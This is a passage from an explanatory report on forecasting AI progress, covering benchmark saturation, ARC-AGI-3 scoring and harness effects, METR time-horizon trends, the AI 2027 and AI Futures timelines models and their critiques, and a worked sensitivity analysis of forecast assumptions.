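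The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the test's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

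A weaker form of the original argument is still useful to forecasters. A sudden rise in a pass-or-fail score is poor evidence of a sudden rise in ability, and a smoother measure may give advance warning of the rise in score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which probability-based measures on small models helped predict results on MMLU and other benchmarks at a much larger scale. Developers can use such measures on their own models, but outsiders often can't because they see only the final answers.

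ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually steep scoring rule. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that needs four times as many actions as a person gets 6% for the level. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%. Without the squaring, the three scores would be 25%, 50% and 100%.

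This rule probably wasn't the main cause of the jump in scores during 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. The models went from failing levels to completing them efficiently, which would have produced a large gain under any scoring rule.

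### Test conditions

The same model can score near the ceiling or well below it, depending on how testers run it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If saturation means a score of at least 90%, the model saturated the benchmark only with the adapted setup.

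The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI found that these two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

Both setups are reasonable. The standard one compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use OpenAI's products. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives too much credit for the higher score to the harness, the software around a model. Weaker models scored much lower with similar help.

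Combining scores from the standard and adapted setups in one trend is an error, and an easy one to make. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in a single column, without stating that the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Scores also depend on the computing budget, more in some setups than in others. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. A $20,000 spending limit would have ruled out every standard run but only two of the six adapted ones.

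Tools and hand-written strategies can have even larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game with no special harness, and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The ARC Prize Foundation excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard, on the grounds that the resulting scores reflect the designer's intelligence as well as the model's.

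Analysts also choose how many attempts to allow per problem. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, it will solve 83% of the problems at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts are far from independent, as METR's data show, so the gain is usually smaller, though it can still be large. Cotra reports that, of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its score on these tasks is therefore 74% if any success counts and 21% if only reliable success does.

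### New benchmarks near zero

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Forecasters had no earlier scores to compare it with, and even a history of scores that low would have helped little. Suppose the best model a year earlier had scored 0.25%. A straight line would then reach 90% in about 360 years and a logistic curve in 11. If the earlier score had been 0.05%, the logistic forecast would be just over three years. A test of 55 games, the number used for the leaderboard, is too small to distinguish 0.25% from 0.05% reliably.

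GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on the adapted setup in September, less than six months after launch.

The second useful score came in July, when GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%. A straight line through that score and the 0.5% from late March reaches 90% in autumn 2029, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it at the start of January 2027. The logistic curve also predicts 73% in mid-November, close to the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup. The match is partly luck, because the curve is sensitive to the launch score. If that score had been 0.2%, as OpenAI's model scored at the time, the forecast date for 90% would be six weeks earlier. A 0.3-point difference near the middle of the scale would hardly change the date.

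The ECI combines benchmarks partly to get around saturation. It probably overestimates how hard the newest ones are, so forecasts based on it would give saturation dates for those benchmarks that are too late.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works only for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks AI can't do at all, Erdil would start from what the human brain needs to learn them, such as computing power and training data, and ask when AI developers will have as much. This avoids treating a score of zero as evidence that success is far away. But it relies on very rough guesses, especially about how much computation it will take to find algorithms as good as the brain's, and it can't predict when a particular benchmark will be saturated.

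A base rate is more practical. Among the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 43% of those less than two years old were saturated according to their index. For a new benchmark, a forecaster could start from roughly even odds of saturation within two or three years and adjust for how hard developers are likely to work on it. The 43% figure may be somewhat high, because the sample favours benchmarks that developers chose to report.

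### How past forecasts turned out

David Owen's early study, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), tested extrapolations from smaller models to models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score is easier to predict because jumps on different tasks come at different times, so averaging smooths them out.

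Those errors translate into more months when scores are near the ceiling. At the pace in the worked example with a 100% ceiling, a model that scores 84% when the forecast was 90% is eight months behind, and one that scores 72% is a year and a half behind. Owen also predicted scores from known amounts of compute. Anyone forecasting a date has to predict the compute as well, which adds to the error.

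The forecasts that events have tested since then were mostly too cautious.

| Forecast or expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 | About a working week by November |
| Lee, April 2026: week-long tasks at some point in 2027, if the trend continued | About a working week by November 2026 |
| ARC Prize, before launch: AI would need more actions than people even on games it could solve | By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels |

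The first two concern time horizons, which have no fixed ceiling, and the evidence for their outcome is a press report about a changed set of tasks. ARC Prize's expectation is the most instructive for benchmark forecasts because its staff misjudged which part of the test would stay difficult, even though they had designed it and watched early models play it.

These cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and they aren't a random sample, because a forecaster is more likely to write about a striking miss than an ordinary success. They also don't justify moving every date earlier. In March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. That correction may prove too large, because a horizon of 40 hours in November that doubled every 3.6 months would still be below 60 hours at the end of December.

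## Timelines models: defining the event and setting what data cannot

A timelines model predicts when an event will happen that no benchmark measures directly, such as AI taking over the work of AI researchers, whereas a benchmark forecast predicts a score that anyone can look up. The forecaster has to define the event, decide which benchmark result would correspond to it, and estimate how much AI will speed up its own development before then. Past data constrain these choices only loosely, and some of them hardly at all.

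### Which event?

Forecasters use many names for advanced AI, and the definitions differ a lot. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses the most detailed set. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks the first five events in the table.

| Event | Rough definition | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes as productively as an AI company whose coders all matched its best, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each | AI Futures Project |
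| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
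| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Minimal AGI | Can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Shane Legg |
| AGI | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Demis Hassabis |
| Transformative AI | Changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Ajeya Cotra |

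DeepMind co-founders Legg and Hassabis seem to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) a year or two apart, but they may be forecasting different events. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports Legg's forecast. A month earlier, the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few people could do. Both forecasts would be right if minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and Hassabis's version in 2029.

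The same forecasters can also seem bold or cautious depending on which event a reader picks. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but gave TED-AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Other forecasts are too vague to compare. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 and described it in several places. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is largely an attempt to turn those descriptions into a testable prediction.

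Some disagreement comes from how a question is asked rather than how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how the survey asked the question. The AI Futures Project notes that answers also changed greatly when the survey gave respondents a year and asked for a probability, instead of giving them a probability and asking for a year.

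### Turning the event into a time horizon

To extrapolate METR's trend to one of these events, a forecaster has to choose the time horizon at which the event would happen. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon adds 3.32 doublings, which take about 12 months at METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months and about 23 months at the older figure of seven months.

| Change in the required horizon | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
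|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 year to 3 years | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Any tenfold increase | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| From 1.5 months to 10 years | 6.3 | 23 months | 44 months |

Forecasters disagree about the time horizon an AI must reach to meet a coding milestone. For the superhuman coder in AI 2027, Nikola Jurkovic used a month and a half, while Eli Lifland used ten years. For the Automated Coder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used three years and later one year.

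Lifland's number was so high because METR's tasks are tidier than a company's real work, and requiring a longer horizon is one way to allow for that. The right allowance is still unclear. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam, who uses 80% horizons, finds a far larger gap, with the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. At the current pace, a factor of three adds about six months to a forecast and a factor of 111 adds two years.

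The kind of coding matters too. Redwood Research puts the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks at around 20 times METR's figure. On these estimates, the same models could have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software projects than on a random sample of company work. A forecaster who doesn't say which kind of work the event requires leaves the horizon ambiguous by more than five doublings.

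### AI 2027's timelines model

The AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025 with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June, the blogger titotal worked through the model's code and set out its assumptions in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The simpler of its two versions starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, roughly METR's estimate for the best model in early 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to nine months. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% of the probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a superexponential curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the superexponential curve, *n* doublings take

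time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The simulation stops when the horizon reaches the forecaster's requirement. Counting a month as 167 working hours, the central values give these waits:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

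The choice of required horizon changes the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve, because the later doublings are so short.

The model then adds some months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research. Algorithmic progress starts about 10% faster than it would without AI and accelerates as the simulated AI gets closer to the target, while growth in compute is unaffected. The model repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn parameters to produce a range of dates.

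Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second version, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to about 100 hours and adds a series of delays because real work is harder than a benchmark, with larger and more complex codebases, for example. In titotal's reading of the central values, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the delays another 24.5, so more than half of the combined time comes from direct guesses about how long each gap will take to close. The models' median dates for a superhuman coder were in 2027 or 2028, depending on the settings.

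### The critique

titotal's strongest objection is that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, even if today's AI can do almost nothing.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace, but they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months because the formula's curve is superexponential.

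The 10% figure largely determines that curve, yet the original model included no uncertainty about it. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, the wait is 37 months if each doubling is 10% faster than the last, 51 months if 5% faster and 28 months if 15% faster. A caption on AI 2027's website used 15%, although the model used 10%. The model also included no uncertainty about the starting horizon, despite METR's wide error bars, but the nanosecond test suggests that this omission mattered much less.

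The model also fits the past badly. titotal ran the model's formula for research speed-ups backwards in time and found that AI progress in early 2025 should have been about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. The formula would match that estimate only if a superhuman coder sped up algorithmic progress by just 17% or so, which would remove most of the feedback from the forecast. With the speed-ups included, the central superexponential curve didn't match METR's historical horizons at all, and the supposedly exponential curve was also superexponential.

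For the preferred version of the model, the write-up fitted a logistic curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen separately, so the data had less influence than readers might have thought. Lifland's 80% interval for matching the best humans ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up misleading.

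The curve also depended on judgment. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a maximum RE-Bench score of 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving on the benchmark. That result is implausible and mostly shows that fitting a logistic curve is a poor way to estimate its maximum, but it also means that the data did not determine the maximum used in the forecast.

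### The reply

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that a widely shared chart of AI 2027's time-horizon forecast didn't represent typical runs of the model. They dropped an argument that the shrinking delay between training an AI model and releasing it supported superexponential growth, since titotal had shown that the shrinking delay was evidence against it. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary and that the write-up should have explained which dates were judgments. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

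They did not change their position on the main question. They argued that a model restricted to what the data can establish would leave out important factors, such as AI automating its own development, and that forecasters should be free to adjust a fitted result. They defended the assumed RE-Bench maximum on the grounds that reference solutions already scored 1.0, so a curve that levelled off at 0.5 made no sense. They still thought superexponential growth plausible because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

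Before the critique appeared, Lifland had built a revised model that let the 10% figure vary and allowed superexponential growth to start later. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. titotal welcomed the added uncertainty but thought the curve was no better justified.

Both sides had a point. Leaving out feedback because it is hard to measure amounts to assuming it is zero, which is also a judgment. But a model with many guessed parameters is mainly a precise statement of its makers' beliefs, and its smooth probability curves are easy to mistake for measurements. The 2027 date looked more plausible in November 2026 than it had in June 2025, but that doesn't make the original model sound, since it had errors that its makers went on to correct.

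### The AI Futures Model

The new model, released in December 2025, ties time horizons to effective compute rather than to the date alone. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the trend bends if growth in compute slows or research speeds up. Research progress depends on human and AI labour, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model first simulates the automation of coding, then the automation of research taste, and finally AI improving itself without human researchers. The AI Futures Project says only some of the parameter values have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses.

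With central settings and superexponential growth, the old model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one forecast it in December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Revised estimates, mostly of time-horizon growth | 1 year |
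| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

New measurements accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years, because they showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changed assumptions and corrected mistakes. The old model had left out the fact that software improvements tend to become harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help researchers before it could fully automate coding.

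With Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland then used judgment to move it to mid-2032, allowing for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's output but noted how much it depended on the shape of the curve. Replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using a doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

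Such differences are smaller when growth is very fast. With other settings at their defaults, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* projected a superhuman AI researcher in July 2027 for a two-month doubling time and in January 2027 for a one-month doubling time.

### METR's simpler version

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and built an alternative with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that one parameter of the larger model, which sets whether successive time-horizon doublings get easier, can alone move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter, so his model doesn't use them.

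It forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*, directly from effective compute:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Here σ is the logistic S-curve, *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation spreads. In Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for *f* to rise from 50% to 73%. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the rise would take between seven and 20 months.

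Automation then feeds back into research. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their labour on those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is two when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Research output is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where *L* is human labour, and α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. Software efficiency grows in proportion to R × S^(−β), so a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

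Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Slow automation and a large β delay it most, while the other parameters have modest effects. Kwa made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never does quite all of the research. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model's date of December 2031 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls Kwa's model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and Kwa took the parameter values from other timelines models and from asking colleagues. The model took about 15 hours to build, and Kwa doubts it can be backtested, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Its parameter values are still guesses, though having fewer of them makes them easier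 to find and dispute.

One of Kwa's assumptions now looks doubtful. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and gave labour a small role, with α no higher than 0.35. Even at 0.35, AI would have to do 86% of the tasks for automation alone to double the pace of software progress. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, either AI has taken on a much larger share of the tasks since January or labour matters more than Kwa assumed.

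### How the medians moved

The published forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones during 2026. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, already later than the model's output of December 2028. The table lists the forecasts published after that.

| Published | Event | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2032 | Late 2029 |
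| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the change, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder target than an Automated Coder.

Data and judgment both contributed to the April revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added new models and switched to METR's expanded task suite. It also shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

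The update doesn't divide the shift between these causes, but assuming simple exponential growth gives a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching three years from there takes 12.3 doublings, and reaching one year takes 10.7. In this simplified calculation, Kokotajlo's two changes together shorten the wait by 25 months, and the lower requirement accounts for six to nine of them, depending on which change is applied first. The lower requirement therefore probably accounts for a quarter to a third of the shift, though the real model isn't a simple exponential and Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half.

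Even the shorter doubling time came partly from reexamining old results, not just from new data. Opus 4.6 also raised the latest measured horizon, made the recent trend steeper and led Kokotajlo to conclude that a shorter horizon would be enough. These conclusions may all be reasonable, but treating them as three independent reasons for an earlier date would count one model three times.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their reliance on time horizons. They considered it unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

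wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Using the full model's requirement of 32 adds less than four months, so this method avoids the worst problem with time horizons.

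The current uplift matters far more, and nobody knows it well. A survey at Anthropic gave an average multiplier of 4, while the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The model predicts the Automated Coder in September 2027 with the first value and in April 2030 with the second. METR's trials may understate the uplift, because METR found that some developers refused to take part or to submit work they expected AI to speed up. The staff survey may overstate it, because it relies on people's own estimates.

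Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August update made all its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts no longer include political delays, so they differ slightly in meaning from some earlier ones.

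New evidence mattered most in the November revision, whose largest single cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter distributions but selected only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. The new forecast therefore depends on how the model behaves in runs they had considered very unlikely in August. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later.

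The simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The latest date, which falls outside the headline year, comes from extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

Comparing the AI 2027 scenario with events gives another forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, the AI Futures Project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

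### Biological anchors

Before forecasters had time horizons to extrapolate, they used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. It then projected when developers could afford that much, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

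The assumption about algorithmic progress probably contributed more to the forecast's error than any other input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In METR's model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year in January 2026, which halves the compute needed about every five months. That rate is uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

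A later model by Tom Davidson used the same approach to estimate the compute needed and added the effect of AI automating research. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and that updating those inputs brings the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The predicted date can therefore move much earlier without any change to the brain-based estimate of the compute needed.

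Faster progress also makes the brain estimate less important. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast 2.7 years too early. With the same growth in compute but Cotra's slower algorithmic progress, the error would be about 5.6 years.

The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, citing Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted around the turn of the century that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. It still prefers to extrapolate benchmarks now that they exist. Extrapolating benchmarks removes the need to compare computers with brains, but the forecaster then has to decide what level of performance is enough.

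### Why the same trends may imply later dates

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may think benchmarks are a poor guide to the event, in which case fast progress on METR's chart gives them little reason to change their minds.

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies a similar argument to METR's report on Anthropic, which concerns the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI may require data from fields outside AI, which could take much longer to collect, and METR's evidence doesn't address that step. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have established it.

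Part of this dispute is again about definitions. Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project reserves that word for something much stronger. So by the project's definition, a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is not a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. But the underlying disagreement remains, because the project models general ability as following fairly directly from progress in AI research.

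Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, which is about 30% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute, so Tadepalli expects the extra compute to have mattered about as much as AI's direct help.

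This is a serious objection to extrapolating the acceleration, since a company can't shift compute towards experiments indefinitely. But if Anthropic moved the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still have partly caused the acceleration.

Tadepalli also questions reports of very large uplifts. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

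The comparison makes the largest self-reports hard to believe, but 1.3 is probably too low for AI's total contribution. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answer measures only the gain since GPT-5.2. It also comes from a different company. Tadepalli, too, expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

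Tadepalli also argues that if AI assistance were already decisive, the company with the strongest internal models should have pulled ahead of its competitors. Instead, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up with the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google DeepMind's reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. But public releases are weak evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a large lead internally.

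Recent forecasting results favour the other side. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes current benchmark trends will soon slow. It is much weaker evidence against Tadepalli's main argument, because those forecasts weren't about how long it will take to get from automated AI research to expert-level work in every field.

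## Testing how much the choices matter

A forecaster can measure how much a dispute like the one between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project matters without settling it. They can change the disputed assumption, rerun the forecast and count how many months the predicted date moves.

The forecaster first lists each step, from choosing a measure to reading off a date, along with the option they used and the alternatives a competent analyst could defend. Other people's forecasts are a good source of alternatives, because someone has already argued for them. The list should exclude options that are wrong, such as mixing ARC-AGI-3 scores from two different setups. It will also miss any choice the forecaster made without noticing, and rerunning the forecast can't fix that omission.

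### One choice at a time, then all together

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when METR's 50% time horizon will reach 160 hours, about a working month. They start from 16 hours and use METR's doubling time since 2019 of 196.5 days. Reaching 160 hours then takes 3.32 doublings, or 21.4 months.

Three of the choices behind that figure have obvious alternatives. The starting horizon could be eight hours, because METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction. The doubling time could be the 130.8 days that METR estimated for models since 2023, or the 3.6 months it reported in November 2026. The target could be 1,600 hours if the forecaster thinks the event requires almost ten months of work.

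Changing one choice at a time is quick to do and easy to explain. Starting from eight hours adds 6.5 months to the wait, and the higher target adds 21.4 months. The two shorter doubling times reduce the wait by 7.2 and 9.5 months.

However, adding up the separate effects of the lower start, the higher target and the fastest pace gives a wait of 39.9 months, while making all three changes at once gives 27.5 months. The wait is shorter because the faster pace also shortens the extra doublings that the other two changes require. The forecaster has to run every combination to catch such interactions. The table gives all twelve waits in months.

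| Start | Target | 196.5 days per doubling | 130.8 days | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 160 hours | 21.4 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| 8 hours | 160 hours | 27.9 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| 16 hours | 1,600 hours | 42.9 | 28.6 | 23.9 |
| 8 hours | 1,600 hours | 49.3 | 32.8 | 27.5 |

These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast. By November 2026, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take about 40 hours, well above either starting point.

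To rank the choices, the forecaster can change each one under every combination of the others and record how far the date moves. The next table lists these shifts, again in months.

| Choice | Smallest effect | Average effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: 160 or 1,600 hours | 12.0 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Doubling time: 196.5 days or 3.6 months | 9.5 | 15.7 | 21.8 |
| Start: 16 or 8 hours | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

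On average, the target and the doubling time matter about equally, and each matters roughly three times as much as the start. Changing one choice at a time from the original forecast instead made the target appear more than twice as important as the doubling time.

The choice of target also differs in kind from the other choices, because reaching a 160-hour horizon and reaching a 1,600-hour horizon are different events. A forecaster should therefore report a separate range for each, here 12.0 to 27.9 months for 160 hours and 23.9 to 49.3 months for 1,600 hours. Within each range, the doubling time matters most, so better data on it would help most.

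Choices interact in real data too. In its March review, METR found that using only the private tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Correcting for noisy task lengths lowered it by 36% on the full suite but by only 26% on the private tasks. With both changes, METR got a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, whereas applying the 40% and 36% cuts in succession would give about 4 hours 35 minutes.

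The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of choices. Ten choices with three options each require 59,049 runs, which is easy for a fitted line but not for a slow simulation. If the simulation is slow, the forecaster can run a random sample of the combinations.

### Leaving out data points

A forecast may also depend heavily on one model. Forecasters can check this by refitting the trend without each model in turn. On METR's newer suite, the horizons are 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. These five models were released between May 2024 and November 2025, and a line fitted to them alone implies that the horizon doubles every 90 days.

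| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 90 days |
| GPT-4o | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 days |
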